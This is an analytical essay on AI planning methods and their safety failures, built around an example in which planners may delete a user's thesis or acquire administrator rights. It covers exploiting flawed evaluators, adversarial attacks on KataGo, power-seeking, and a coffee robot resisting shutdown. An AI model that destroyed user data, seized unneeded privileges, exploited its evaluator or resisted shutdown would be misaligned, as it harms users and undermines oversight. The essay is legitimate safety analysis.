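Engineers often find strict HTN planners frustrating, because one missing method can make a solvable problem unsolvable. One remedy is task insertion, which lets the planner add actions that no method calls for. Engineers can then leave the hierarchy incomplete, as Alford, Bercher and Aha explain in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*.

Suppose the only method in a planner's library for updating a computer is the action install-update, which requires free space. If the disk is full, a strict HTN planner fails. A planner with task insertion can free space first, and the shortest way to do that is to delete the thesis.

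Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, write that an ordinary HTN library specifies "what must not be in a plan", while a library with insertion specifies "what has to be in a plan". They also prove that unrestricted insertion makes plan existence decidable, because the planner can cut out repeated recursion and insert the actions it still needs, which limits the length of the shortest solution. Unrestricted insertion therefore makes planning easier to analyse, but the library no longer rules anything out.

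In hierarchical goal networks, described in the paper by Shivashankar and colleagues, methods split goals into subgoals instead of tasks into subtasks. To achieve a goal, the planner may use either a method or any applicable action that adds one of the goal's facts without deleting another, even if no method mentions that action.

This is enough to undo the protection in the disk-space example. Suppose the only method for the goal {space} is to achieve {admin} first and then {space}. Delete-thesis is applicable at the start and adds space, so the planner may choose it without using the method. Even after getting administrator rights, it could delete the thesis. The author can prevent this by changing the goal to {space, thesis}, which makes delete-thesis irrelevant, as in backward chaining.

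One planner for these networks, GoDeL, has two further fallbacks. If methods and relevant actions don't lead to a plan, it looks for landmarks, which are facts that every solution must make true at some point, and uses them as subgoals. If that fails too, it tries any applicable action. GoDeL is therefore complete even with an empty library. No planner can have this kind of completeness and also the protection of a strict library, because a complete planner has to return a harmful plan when no other plan exists.

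There are good practical reasons to accept the trade-off. On a warehouse benchmark, GoDeL with a moderately complete method library clearly outperformed an earlier goal-network planner with the full library. Goal-network methods were also shorter, with descriptions totaling 1,120 symbols across five test domains, compared with 2,138 for SHOP2, SHOP's successor. In a route-finding domain, SHOP2 solved only the smallest problems, and it solved none after the experimenters shuffled its methods.

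### Methods written by language models

A planner can also have a language model write missing methods. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) adds this to a SHOP-style planner. When no method leads to a plan for a compound task, ChatHTN sends ChatGPT the current state, a description of the task's preconditions and intended effects, and all the available actions. ChatGPT returns a sequence of actions, and the planner continues from there.

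Since ChatGPT's answers are often wrong, the planner ChatHTN adds a verifier task after each decomposition. The verifier is an action that changes nothing and can be applied only if the task's intended effects hold. ChatHTN is therefore sound, meaning that every plan it returns achieves the tasks as described.

The verifier doesn't check for other changes. If free-space has no method and its only intended effect is space, ChatGPT can answer "delete-thesis" and pass. The human-written methods may be as careful as before, but they don't limit the means used where a method is missing. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were also surprised to find that ChatGPT's decompositions could interact badly with methods that worked correctly without them, so they added verifiers after the human-written methods as well.

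The original ChatHTN didn't keep ChatGPT's answers. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes a later version that turns each successful answer into a permanent method. It finds the preconditions of the answer's action sequence by regression from the intended effects, and replaces specific objects with variables. Generalizing this way makes sense for rescuing survivors, where a method learned from Maria's case should also work for John. But in a version of the disk-space task where the delete action takes a file name, one answer that deletes the thesis would become a general rule that any file may be deleted to free space.

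The experiments covered package delivery and search and rescue. The researchers removed one method at a time from a complete library and ran ten problems three times each. With learning, the planner called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems as without it. Success was low when the top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT had to write the whole plan. The researchers measured the number of calls and the number of problems solved, but not unwanted changes.

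By October 2026, the language model was supplying the entire library of methods. The planner ChatHTN+ starts with only actions and task descriptions (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026, *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*). The model's decompositions can now include compound tasks, so methods can be recursive. In one set-up, the planner first learns methods from small practice problems whose solutions a program has verified, then reuses them on larger problems. Without this practice, it reached its limit of 30 prompts and failed on medium and large problems in two of the four test domains. The language model sometimes proposed steps that were valid when taken but led to a dead end much later.

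In these systems, a person no longer writes the methods but still writes the task descriptions. If the intended effects of free-space include keeping the thesis, the verifier rejects any plan that deletes it. The system's safety then depends on how completely someone has described the desired result, which is the problem that method libraries seemed to avoid. A person could also review each new method before the planner stores it, but automation would then save much less labour.

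A language model can help a hierarchical planner without adding to the methods it can use. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), the model writes code for a heuristic that guides the search through existing methods. A bad heuristic can lead the planner to a worse plan, but only to one that the method library already allowed.

### Agents that refuse instructions

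Libraries restrict which actions an agent may use. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) also restricts which states it may enter. Each agent has a set of directives, which are tests that flag forbidden states, such as a drone being in a hazardous zone. The agent alternates between planning and acting. Before each action, it checks the directives against the current state and then against the state the action should produce.

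The experiments compared three agents. The Compliant agent ignores the directives and follows its HTN plan. The Nonadaptive agent stops when it detects a violation and waits for a new command. The Adaptive agent changes its task list and keeps trying to reach the goal.

In the first test domain, O-RESCHU, five drones fly to assigned destinations on a 20 × 20 grid with ten hazardous "red zones" that may move during the flight. Each drone has 38 energy points. A normal step costs 1 point, and a step into, out of or within a red zone costs 20. The results are averages over 100 episodes for each of several rates of zone movement:

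| Agent | Destinations reached (of 5) | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2–2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4–4.5 | 0 |

In the second domain, a game called MONSTER, a single character collects gold while monsters stand on some squares. The Compliant agent walked into monsters and died in more than half of the episodes. The other two agents never violated the directive. The Adaptive agent reached the most goals and collected the most gold.

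The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look, because checking one step ahead is enough to prevent every violation. Red zones and monsters never appear on top of an agent, and the agent can predict exactly where its next step will take it. A drone that ignores the safety directive also usually fails at its task, since entering and leaving a red zone uses 40 points, more than its whole budget. Safety and the task truly conflict only when a hazard covers the destination, and then the Adaptive agent has to give up its goal.

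The Adaptive agent's repair step is more worrying. When the next action would violate a directive, the agent doesn't look for another method but picks, from all the applicable actions that comply, the one that brings it closest to the goal. On a grid this does little harm, because the alternatives are steps in other directions, which the navigation methods use anyway.

On the disk-space task, the same rule could make the agent delete the thesis. Suppose the library contains only the safe method, and a directive forbids the agent to have administrator rights. The planner proposes get-admin, and the check blocks it. Purge-cache and stop-log need administrator rights, so the only permitted action left is delete-thesis, which reaches the goal immediately. The safety directive would thus lead the agent to take an action that its library had excluded. The Nonadaptive agent would stop and leave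 the thesis alone.

A second directive against losing the thesis would fix this case, since the agent stops when no permitted action is left. But the designer would then need a directive for everything the library had implicitly protected. A safer design would let the agent repair its plan only with other methods from the library, and make it stop if none applies. R-HTN's repair procedure is specific to each domain, so a designer could write it this way, though the agent would reach fewer goals.

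Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also acknowledge that looking one step ahead isn't enough where an agent can't turn back, and that when two directives conflict, the current version picks one arbitrarily.

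## Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks many steps ahead, while R-HTN's agents check only one. MCTS tries out sequences of actions in a simulator instead of examining every possibility.

MCTS needs only what Chen and colleagues call generative access, which means that for any state and action, the planner can sample a possible next state but can't see the full list of outcomes or their probabilities. An engineer doesn't have to write methods, or even lists of preconditions and effects. This suits tasks whose outcomes are uncertain or too numerous to list, but it also rules out some safety checks. A reviewer can't look for the thesis in a delete list, because a simulator doesn't have one, and a planner can't regress a goal through an action whose effects it can only sample.

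### How the search works

The search grows a tree whose root is the current state. Each iteration has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the action with the highest selection score until reaching a state with an untried action.
2. Expansion: add the outcome of that action to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation: from the new node, take random actions until the task ends or the run hits a step limit, and score the result. Such a run is called a playout.
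4. Backup: add the score to the running average of every action on the path back to the root.

When time runs out, the agent usually carries out the root action with the most samples, then searches again from wherever that leads.

The best-known selection rule is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which gives each action the score

Q + c√(ln N / n).

Here Q is the average result of the samples that went through the action, n is the number of those samples, N is the number of samples that went through the state, and c is a constant the engineer sets. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. An untried action has an infinite score, so UCT tries every action at least once.

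Suppose the goal on the disk-space task is {space}, and a playout scores higher the sooner it frees space. With c = 1, the position after ten iterations might be:

| Action | Samples (n) | Average (Q) | Exploration bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete-thesis | 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| get-admin | 4 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.26 |

The search returns to deletion. If the averages stay the same, it will sample deletion nine times in a row before the bonus for get-admin has grown enough for the search to choose it.

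The average for get-admin is low partly because it includes every playout that began that way, even those that wasted steps. The average rises as the search concentrates on the better continuations, but a reward for speed alone will always favour deletion. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) note in *C-MCTS* that MCTS with UCT converges to the optimal policy as the number of iterations grows. Given enough time, it therefore deletes the thesis like any other optimal planner. The risks that depend more on the search method appear when the budget is limited or the simulator or evaluator is wrong.

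AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, replaced random playouts with a neural network. The network has two outputs: a prior probability P for each action, and an estimate of the final result, which takes the place of the playout score. The selection rule, a variant of PUCT, becomes

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

KataGo works in much the same way. It was the strongest public Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It learns from games against itself, and training pushes the prior toward the moves that the tree search chose and the value estimate toward the actual winner. Researchers have also used language models for both the prior and the value estimate.

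A good prior lets the search go deeper by skipping unpromising actions, but a bad one can keep it from ever trying an action. Under AlphaZero's rule, the bonus for an untried action is finite. Suppose c = 1, untried actions start with a value of 0, and the best known action is worth 0.90. The search then first tries an action with a prior of 0.001 after more than 800,000 iterations. If that action is the only safe option, a search with an ordinary budget will never try it.

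### Rare and narrow disasters

Sampling can miss unlikely outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it is absent from 800 independent samples is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%.

Suppose an action normally earns 1 but loses 2,000 one time in 1,000. Its true average is about −1, so doing nothing would be better. If a search samples the action 800 times, there is a 45% chance that every sample returns 1 and the action looks safe. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 samples of this action. A real search divides its samples among many actions, and if only 50 of the 800 go through the dangerous one, the search misses the disaster 95% of the time.

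A planner that has the probabilities can avoid this problem by weighting each outcome by its probability. An engineer with only a simulator can make it produce disasters more often than they really occur and correct the averages afterwards, but this requires knowing which disasters to look for.

MCTS can also miss a disaster that involves no chance, if it depends on a precise sequence of moves. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied "shallow traps" in games, where a careless move lets the opponent win within a few moves. They found that such traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. Their evidence suggests that UCT can't identify these traps in chess and spends much of its time searching far deeper than necessary. Minimax search, the traditional method in chess programs,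 does identify them.

The difference comes from how the two methods combine results. Minimax scores each position as if the opponent will choose the best reply, so it finds any forced loss within the depth it searches. UCT starts by averaging the results of random playouts. If the opponent has 30 replies and only one is fatal, about 3% of those playouts begin with it, and the other 97% make the position look safe. UCT samples the opponent's strongest replies more often over time, but the search may end before those replies dominate the average.

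This helps to explain why attempts to extend UCT's success from Go to chess had failed, a puzzle that Ramanujan and colleagues describe in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012). However, *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that UCT and minimax both play the board game Mancala quite well, so the failures in chess don't show that sampling works poorly in general.

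Traps matter less when there is no opponent, because an agent that controls every step can avoid the fatal one. But the search may neglect an action that leads to one good continuation and many bad ones, because its average is low at first. Getting administrator rights is such an action if the user wants the agent to purge the cache and leave everything else alone.

### When the simulator is wrong

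Monte Carlo tree search can't detect a disaster that its simulator never produces, however many samples it takes. Planning requires very many simulated steps, so engineers often use a fast simulator that leaves out details. C-MCTS addresses this by learning about danger in a slower, more accurate simulator before the agent is deployed.

The method separates reward from cost. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. An earlier algorithm, CC-MCP, did this by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and adjusting λ during the search. It estimated costs in the same fast simulator it used for planning, so its cost estimates omitted any danger missing from that simulator.

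C-MCTS works in four steps:

1. Run the agent in the accurate simulator with different values of λ, so that the data includes both cautious and reckless behaviour.
2. Train a group of neural networks, the safety critic, to predict the future cost of each action.
3. Test the planner with this critic in the accurate simulator, and repeat the first two steps until it stays within the limit.
4. After deployment, plan in the fast simulator, but don't expand any action whose predicted cost, added to the cost so far, would exceed the limit.

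The clearest test was an 8 × 8 grid that the agent had to cross from the bottom left to the top right without entering unsafe squares. In the top row, wind pushed the agent down one square with a probability of 0.3. The fast simulator had no wind, while the accurate one used a probability of 0.25. Over 100 episodes, CC-MCP sometimes went along the top row and was blown into unsafe squares. C-MCTS kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations, even though it used 512 planning iterations and CC-MCP used more than a million.

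In the other test, Rocksample, a rover must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, with a limit on how often it may use its sensor. C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP using at most about a thousandth as many planning iterations, and it broke the limit less often. Ordinary MCTS, given the best value of λ in advance, earned about as much reward as C-MCTS but broke the limit much more often. The "cost" here is sensor use rather than damage, so Rocksample mainly shows that C-MCTS can stay within a usage limit.

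In these comparisons, C-MCTS has a better simulator and a training phase that CC-MCP lacks. The results show that accurate information about danger helps, but this benefit isn't specific to tree search, since A\* could use the same critic to discard actions. The advantage also shrinks as the simulator used for training becomes less accurate. When Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the critic in a Rocksample simulator that overstated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5 percent, the agent relied too heavily on its sensor and violated the limit. It was safer when the maximum error was 11.7 percent.

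C-MCTS discards the critic's prediction and leaves an action in the tree if the critic's networks disagree too much about it. It therefore allows actions by default in unfamiliar situations, where the cost is unknown. With a strict threshold for agreement, the planner discarded most of the critic's predictions that an action was unsafe and exceeded the cost limit. A looser threshold made the agent safer. Where the possible damage is severe, blocking actions the networks disagree about would be more cautious, though the agent might then be unable to do much.

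On the disk-space task, a critic trained on a realistic copy of the disk could learn to block purge-cache if that action also deletes the thesis, even when the planner's model omits that effect. Someone would still have to specify a penalty for losing the thesis.

### Choosing among flawed scores

A safety critic is also an evaluator, and it can be wrong. The planner selects the highest-reward action that the critic allows, so it tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates, if they also bring more reward. The effect is stronger and easy to calculate when an evaluator scores the plans directly.

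Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good, but the evaluator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is on average about 1.5 too high among 10 plans and about 3.2 too high among 1,000. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It happens even though the evaluator is unbiased, because choosing the highest score also selects for large errors in the plan's favour.

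This affects any strong optimiser, not just MCTS. A program that used the same evaluator to rank all 1,000 plans would pick the same overrated winner. Searching can still help. If the true quality of the plans also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 1,000 is on average about 2.3 better than a typical plan, though its score is still about 2.3 too high. The danger grows when the evaluator can make rare but enormous errors, because these can determine which plan is chosen.

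MCTS adds repeated sampling, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Averaging 100 independent random playouts cuts the noise to a tenth. A trained value network, however, returns the same score for the same state every time. If it was trained on disks where all the deleted files were junk, it may rate {cache, log, space} as excellent no matter how often the search returns to that state. The search can correct this only by looking further ahead to states that the network scores accurately.

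The risk also depends on how the planner uses the score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the system is being optimised for the helper's output, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output, as when the helper is a tool that only inspects the system's internals. By this reasoning, a value network that scores every plan is more likely to be exploited than a critic that only vetoes some of them.

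### Turner's argument against optimising for evaluations

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that designers should avoid this situation altogether. He criticised designs in which an AI's only aim is to find plans that a "grader" will rate highly, and designs in which an AI picks the best of all possible plans according to a fixed utility function.

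His example is an AI that people want to make diamonds. If it seeks plans that the grader expects to produce many diamonds, a plan that fools the grader may score as well as one that works, or much higher. A smarter grader doesn't solve the problem. Even if a group of enhanced humans spent 5,000 years judging each plan, there are so many possible plans that one would manipulate them into returning a huge number. The grader can be a calculation inside the planner, so the argument applies even if the AI doesn't tamper with anything physical.

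Turner accepts some kinds of planning. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't devoted to maximising their own ratings. Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly and considers only a few plans at a time. It could foresee that fooling itself would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would avoid thoughts that would fool it.

The essay drew several objections. One commenter replied that if planning works well, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, so researchers need to work out how to get the benefits safely. Turner answered that he had no proposal for "the benefits of search without the risks", but thought some of the hardest problems came from the choice of design.

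The same commenter questioned whether fooling an internal grader has much to do with dangerous actions or with how open-ended the task is. Turner responded that open-ended tasks are harder to grade because more can happen in them and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length. That explains why errors would be more common, but the overrated plans wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, and many would probably just fail.

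Another objection was that an AI that searches less thoroughly would be outcompeted by one that searches for the best plan. Turner thought the exhaustive searcher would lose, because it has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Another commenter argued that exhaustive maximisation is useless for realistic planning, because estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that the planner would be choosing plans based on noise.

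The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a narrower search can still select a harmful plan. Humans consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that an agent that tries to avoid them is much better placed than one that seeks them out. A shortlist of three plans is also only as safe as the process that produced it, and training can instil the wrong value just as it can produce the wrong grader. For example, an agent rewarded for what looked like diamonds may come to value pictures of diamonds.

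MCTS falls between Turner's two extremes. It doesn't consider all plans, and a learned prior can keep it close to familiar ones. But it maximises only the evaluator's score, and a larger search budget lets it examine more states that the evaluator may have overrated. Whether the extra search finds more errors than it corrects depends on the evaluator and needs to be tested experimentally.

### More search against a flawed evaluator

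The best evidence comes from attacks on the Go program KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by inducing it to build a large ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's network misjudges these positions, typically estimating its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

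KataGo lost to the adversary less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than the best humans. (A visit is one sample in the tree search.) The adversary won 82 percent at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but won't produce fully robust agents on its own.

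A likely reason is that every extra visit uses the same network. Looking ahead helps once the search reaches positions where the capture is obvious, but until then it repeats the same mistake. The prior may also steer the search away from the moves that would reveal the danger.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The other replaced its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, a different type of network. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

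| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
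| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule prevents it from capturing one in return. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

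The effect of search varies greatly between attacks. Against the separately trained attacker, increasing the defender's search from 512 to 4,096 visits nearly eliminated its losses. Against the final attacker of the series, the defender still lost 42 percent of games with 65,536 visits. Testing only one attack could therefore make search seem either very effective or useless.

Since the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. This risk is a particular concern for AlphaZero-style planners because the search produces the games that train the evaluator. If neither the search nor the evaluator leads play into ring positions, training won't correct their errors there.

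The Go results support Turner's doubts about securing an evaluator, even in a game with fixed rules and few legal moves, where the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. But an outside opponent searched for the errors. The original ring attacker trained for more than 2,200 GPU-days against a frozen target, far more computation than a planner normally spends on a single decision. The experiments don't show how often a planner would find such errors in its own evaluator without an opponent's help.

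Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest faster ways to generate varied attacks, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is still learning.

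## Instrumental subgoals in each kind of planner

A planner with an accurate model and a sound evaluator can still take a dangerous step toward a harmless goal. In the disk-space task, purging a cache is harmless, but the agent must first get administrator access to do it.

### Means, convergent means and landmarks

An agent pursues an instrumental subgoal only as a means to its goal. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of getting into a car to drive somewhere. A terminal goal is one the agent wants for its own sake.

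*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, a robot fetching coffee acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists being switched off before the coffee is ready. If the result of any of these steps were guaranteed anyway, the robot could skip that step, so all three results are instrumental.

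In the disk-space task, administrator rights are an instrumental subgoal of the plan to run get-admin and then purge the cache, because an agent that was sure to have those rights anyway could skip get-admin. Losing the thesis is a side effect of delete-thesis, because if the thesis were going to vanish without freeing any space, doing nothing would still not meet the goal.

Ward and colleagues also apply a version of the test to behaviour alone, by changing the situation and watching whether the agent adapts. This can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but presumably the extra sentence just made the request look more dangerous.

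By Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), a convergent instrumental subgoal is useful for many different goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. How likely they are to do so is disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates three strengths of the claim for an agent with randomly generated goals choosing between two options. The agent may be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option (the one that gives more power, say) as the other, strictly more likely to choose it, or almost certain to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a tendency to pursue power doesn't determine how much power an agent will pursue. For example, money is useful for almost any goal, but few people rob banks to get it.

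A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a task. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) notes that the facts in the initial state and the goal are trivially landmarks. The interesting ones lie in between. Unlike an instrumental subgoal, which belongs to a particular plan, a landmark belongs to the task, so if gaining administrator rights is a landmark, no sound planner can solve the task without it.

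Whether a subgoal is convergent depends on whether it stays useful when the goal changes. In the disk-space task, seven achievable goals don't include administrator rights and aren't already met at the start. Four of them don't require keeping the thesis, and delete-thesis achieves each of those in one step. The other three do require keeping it, and all three need administrator rights. On a real computer, administrator rights would help with far more goals.

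### Administrator rights in four planners

All four kinds of planner can produce the plan that gets administrator rights and purges the cache, but they represent the rights differently.

| Planner | Where admin appears | What the record shows about its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | In the subgoal {admin, cache}, or as an open condition of purge-cache | Purge-cache requires it |
| Forward search | In the state {thesis, cache, log, admin} | Nothing, until a later action uses it |
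| HTN | As the effect of get-admin, a step in the method for free-space | The author of the method put that step before purge-cache |
| MCTS | In the state that follows get-admin | The average score of the branch and its number of samples |

Backward chaining explicitly lists admin among the facts still needed, but the list doesn't show which ones came from the user. In {admin, cache, thesis}, the thesis is part of the goal and the other two facts are only means, but a reader needs the path back to the goal to tell them apart.

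An HTN planner is given the step of getting administrator rights as part of its method for purging the cache. The person who wrote the method has already worked out that the step is needed, so the planner doesn't have to. The reason for the step may exist only in that person's head or in a comment.

MCTS has no explicit subgoals. Suppose the goal is {space, thesis}, and a playout scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Every playout that starts with delete-thesis fails, so that action averages 0. After get-admin, only three actions have any effect, and two of them, purge-cache and stop-log, reach the goal. A long enough random playout from there succeeds about two times in three. The search therefore favours get-admin almost from the start, and get-admin's average climbs toward 1 as more samples go to the two safe continuations. To learn what the admin rights are for, a reader has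 to look at the actions further down the branch. If the simulator represents the computer as a block of memory, there may be no fact called admin to look for.

### Does backward chaining lead to more of these subgoals?

Backward chaining turns every unmet precondition into a subgoal, but the disk-space task doesn't support the conclusion that it is more prone to dangerous subgoals than the other methods. Two of the six nodes in the backward search from {space} contain admin, compared with eight of the ten states that forward search can reach. Neither count predicts the plan, because an optimal planner searching in either direction deletes the thesis and never gets administrator rights.

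Backward search also generates many subgoals that the final plan doesn't use. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever admin appeared in a subgoal could therefore go off during a search that ends in delete-thesis. The alarm might still be useful, but it wouldn't mean that the agent was about to acquire anything.

Search direction can matter for planners that stop at the first plan they find, but either direction can be the one that gains power. With get-admin first in the action order, as before, depth-first forward search acquires rights it never uses, and depth-first backward search doesn't. Suppose the order is instead purge-cache, delete-thesis, get-admin, stop-log. Forward search can't apply purge-cache yet, so it moves on and deletes the thesis. Backward search starts with purge-cache, finds that it needs admin rights, and returns a plan that acquires them and leaves the thesis intact.

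A backward-chaining planner that considers only relevant actions never adds get-admin unless a later step or the goal needs admin, so every power the agent acquires has a recorded use. Forward search does not guarantee this. It is clear from the algorithm that backward chaining makes instrumental subgoals easier to see. The claim that it is also more prone to them remains an intuition, because there seems to be no experiment that compares how often different planners adopt them on realistic tasks.

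### When protecting the thesis requires more power

For the goal {space, thesis}, admin is a landmark because every plan must use purge-cache or stop-log, and both need administrator rights. It is not a landmark for {space} alone, because the agent can delete the thesis instead. When the user adds the thesis to the goal to protect it, the agent must therefore gain administrator rights to achieve the goal.

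Raising the cost of delete-thesis above 2 has a weaker effect. Every optimal plan then includes getting administrator rights, but admin is still not a landmark, because deleting the thesis remains a valid plan. A planner that accepts any valid plan might still return that one.

An engineer can resolve this conflict by changing the available actions. If purge-cache required permission only for the cache, the agent could free space and keep the thesis without becoming an administrator. The engineer could also add an action that gives up admin rights and make giving them up part of the goal. Having admin rights would still be a landmark, but the agent wouldn't keep them.

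An auditor would want a program to find such conflicts. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so practical programs look for only some landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues use a form of backward chaining that begins with the goals. For each landmark that isn't true at the start, their program takes the actions that could achieve it earliest and looks for a precondition they all share. It then checks each such candidate by removing every action that adds it and tests whether the delete-relaxed task is still solvable. If it isn't, the candidate is a landmark.

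For the goal {space, thesis}, this program would miss admin. The earliest action that adds space is delete-thesis, which doesn't require administrator rights, so admin never becomes a candidate. Even if it did, it would fail the check, because delete-thesis still solves the relaxed task without get-admin. The relaxed task ignores deletions, so the thesis remains after delete-thesis runs.

Keyder, Richter and Helmert, in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs*, recover some of this lost information by tracking small sets of facts as well as single ones. Pairs are enough here. Delete-thesis can't make "space and thesis" true together, so the plan must use purge-cache or stop-log, and both require admin. In tests on standard planning problems, pairs added few single-fact landmarks. The average count rose to 5 percent above that of an earlier method in a blocks domain and didn't rise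 at all in an airport domain. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the sets, and *Relevance Score* (2024) reports that landmark methods often stay within the delete relaxation despite its limits. That is reasonable for speeding up a search, but the landmarks that exist only because something must not be destroyed matter for an audit, because they reveal a conflict between avoiding damage and avoiding power.

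Ordinary backward search finds this landmark in one step, because it rules out delete-thesis and both remaining subgoals contain admin.

In an HTN planner, landmarks also depend on the method library. Höller and Bercher (2021), in *Landmark Generation in HTN Planning*, extend landmarks to include tasks and methods that every solution must contain. If the only method for free-space is to get administrator rights and purge the cache, getting those rights is a landmark even when the user asked only for free space. No algorithm can identify every landmark of every HTN problem, but Höller and Bercher's runs in polynomial time and found more than twice as many as an earlier algorithm on a widely used set of benchmarks. For planners whose methods split goals instead of tasks, *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016) computes separate landmarks for each method.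 A reviewer could use these landmarks to compare methods by the powers they require.

Planners use landmarks mainly to guide the search. Hoffmann and colleagues built a control loop that passes landmarks to an ordinary planner as intermediate goals. It consistently made the forward planner FF faster, though the plans were usually slightly longer. But an intermediate goal can be dangerous on its own. For the goal {space, thesis}, the thesis already exists, so the next fact to achieve is space. If a loop passed only {space} to the planner, the planner could delete the thesis and make the full goal impossible.

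### Constraints that come with a subgoal

In a well-made plan, a subgoal has the unstated condition that achieving it must not interfere with the rest of the plan. Some AI safety researchers have argued that this condition resembles corrigibility, an AI's openness to being corrected by people.

Their first example is someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. Buying cocoa powder is a different kind of goal because it is only a step toward the cake. If the oven melted or the eggs broke during the shopping trip, the person couldn't bake it, so they have a reason to leave everything else the recipe needs intact.

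The second example is a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant. Baking a customer's cake is now a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he has reason to avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any dish might need. Other chefs are working too, so he should leave spare eggs where the others can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are convergent resources in this kitchen. This chef has a reason to keep them available to the others, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will seize such resources.

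The researchers then propose dropping the terminal goal. An AI whose highest goals were like the chef's cake would try not to obstruct subgoals that are useful for many purposes, including those of people with different aims. They hope it would also act predictably and make its behaviour easy to inspect. They suggest working out these constraints formally, and training systems to cooperate with many others on shared tasks to see whether the constraints emerge.

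A critic objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Any agents that know they share an aim have reason to coordinate, whether or not their goals are instrumental. The example doesn't explain why a chef would be considerate to a taxi driver across town. The critic also said the example lacks a restaurant owner to direct the chefs. Without a terminal goal, the critic predicted, an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots.

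A co-author replied that the proposal concerns subgoals rather than separate agents. Each subgoal is an optimisation problem with constraints, and the hope is that roughly the same constraints appear for many different final goals. An agent that respected them could build batteries and robots, but only in ways that left other plans workable and made the products easy for others to use.

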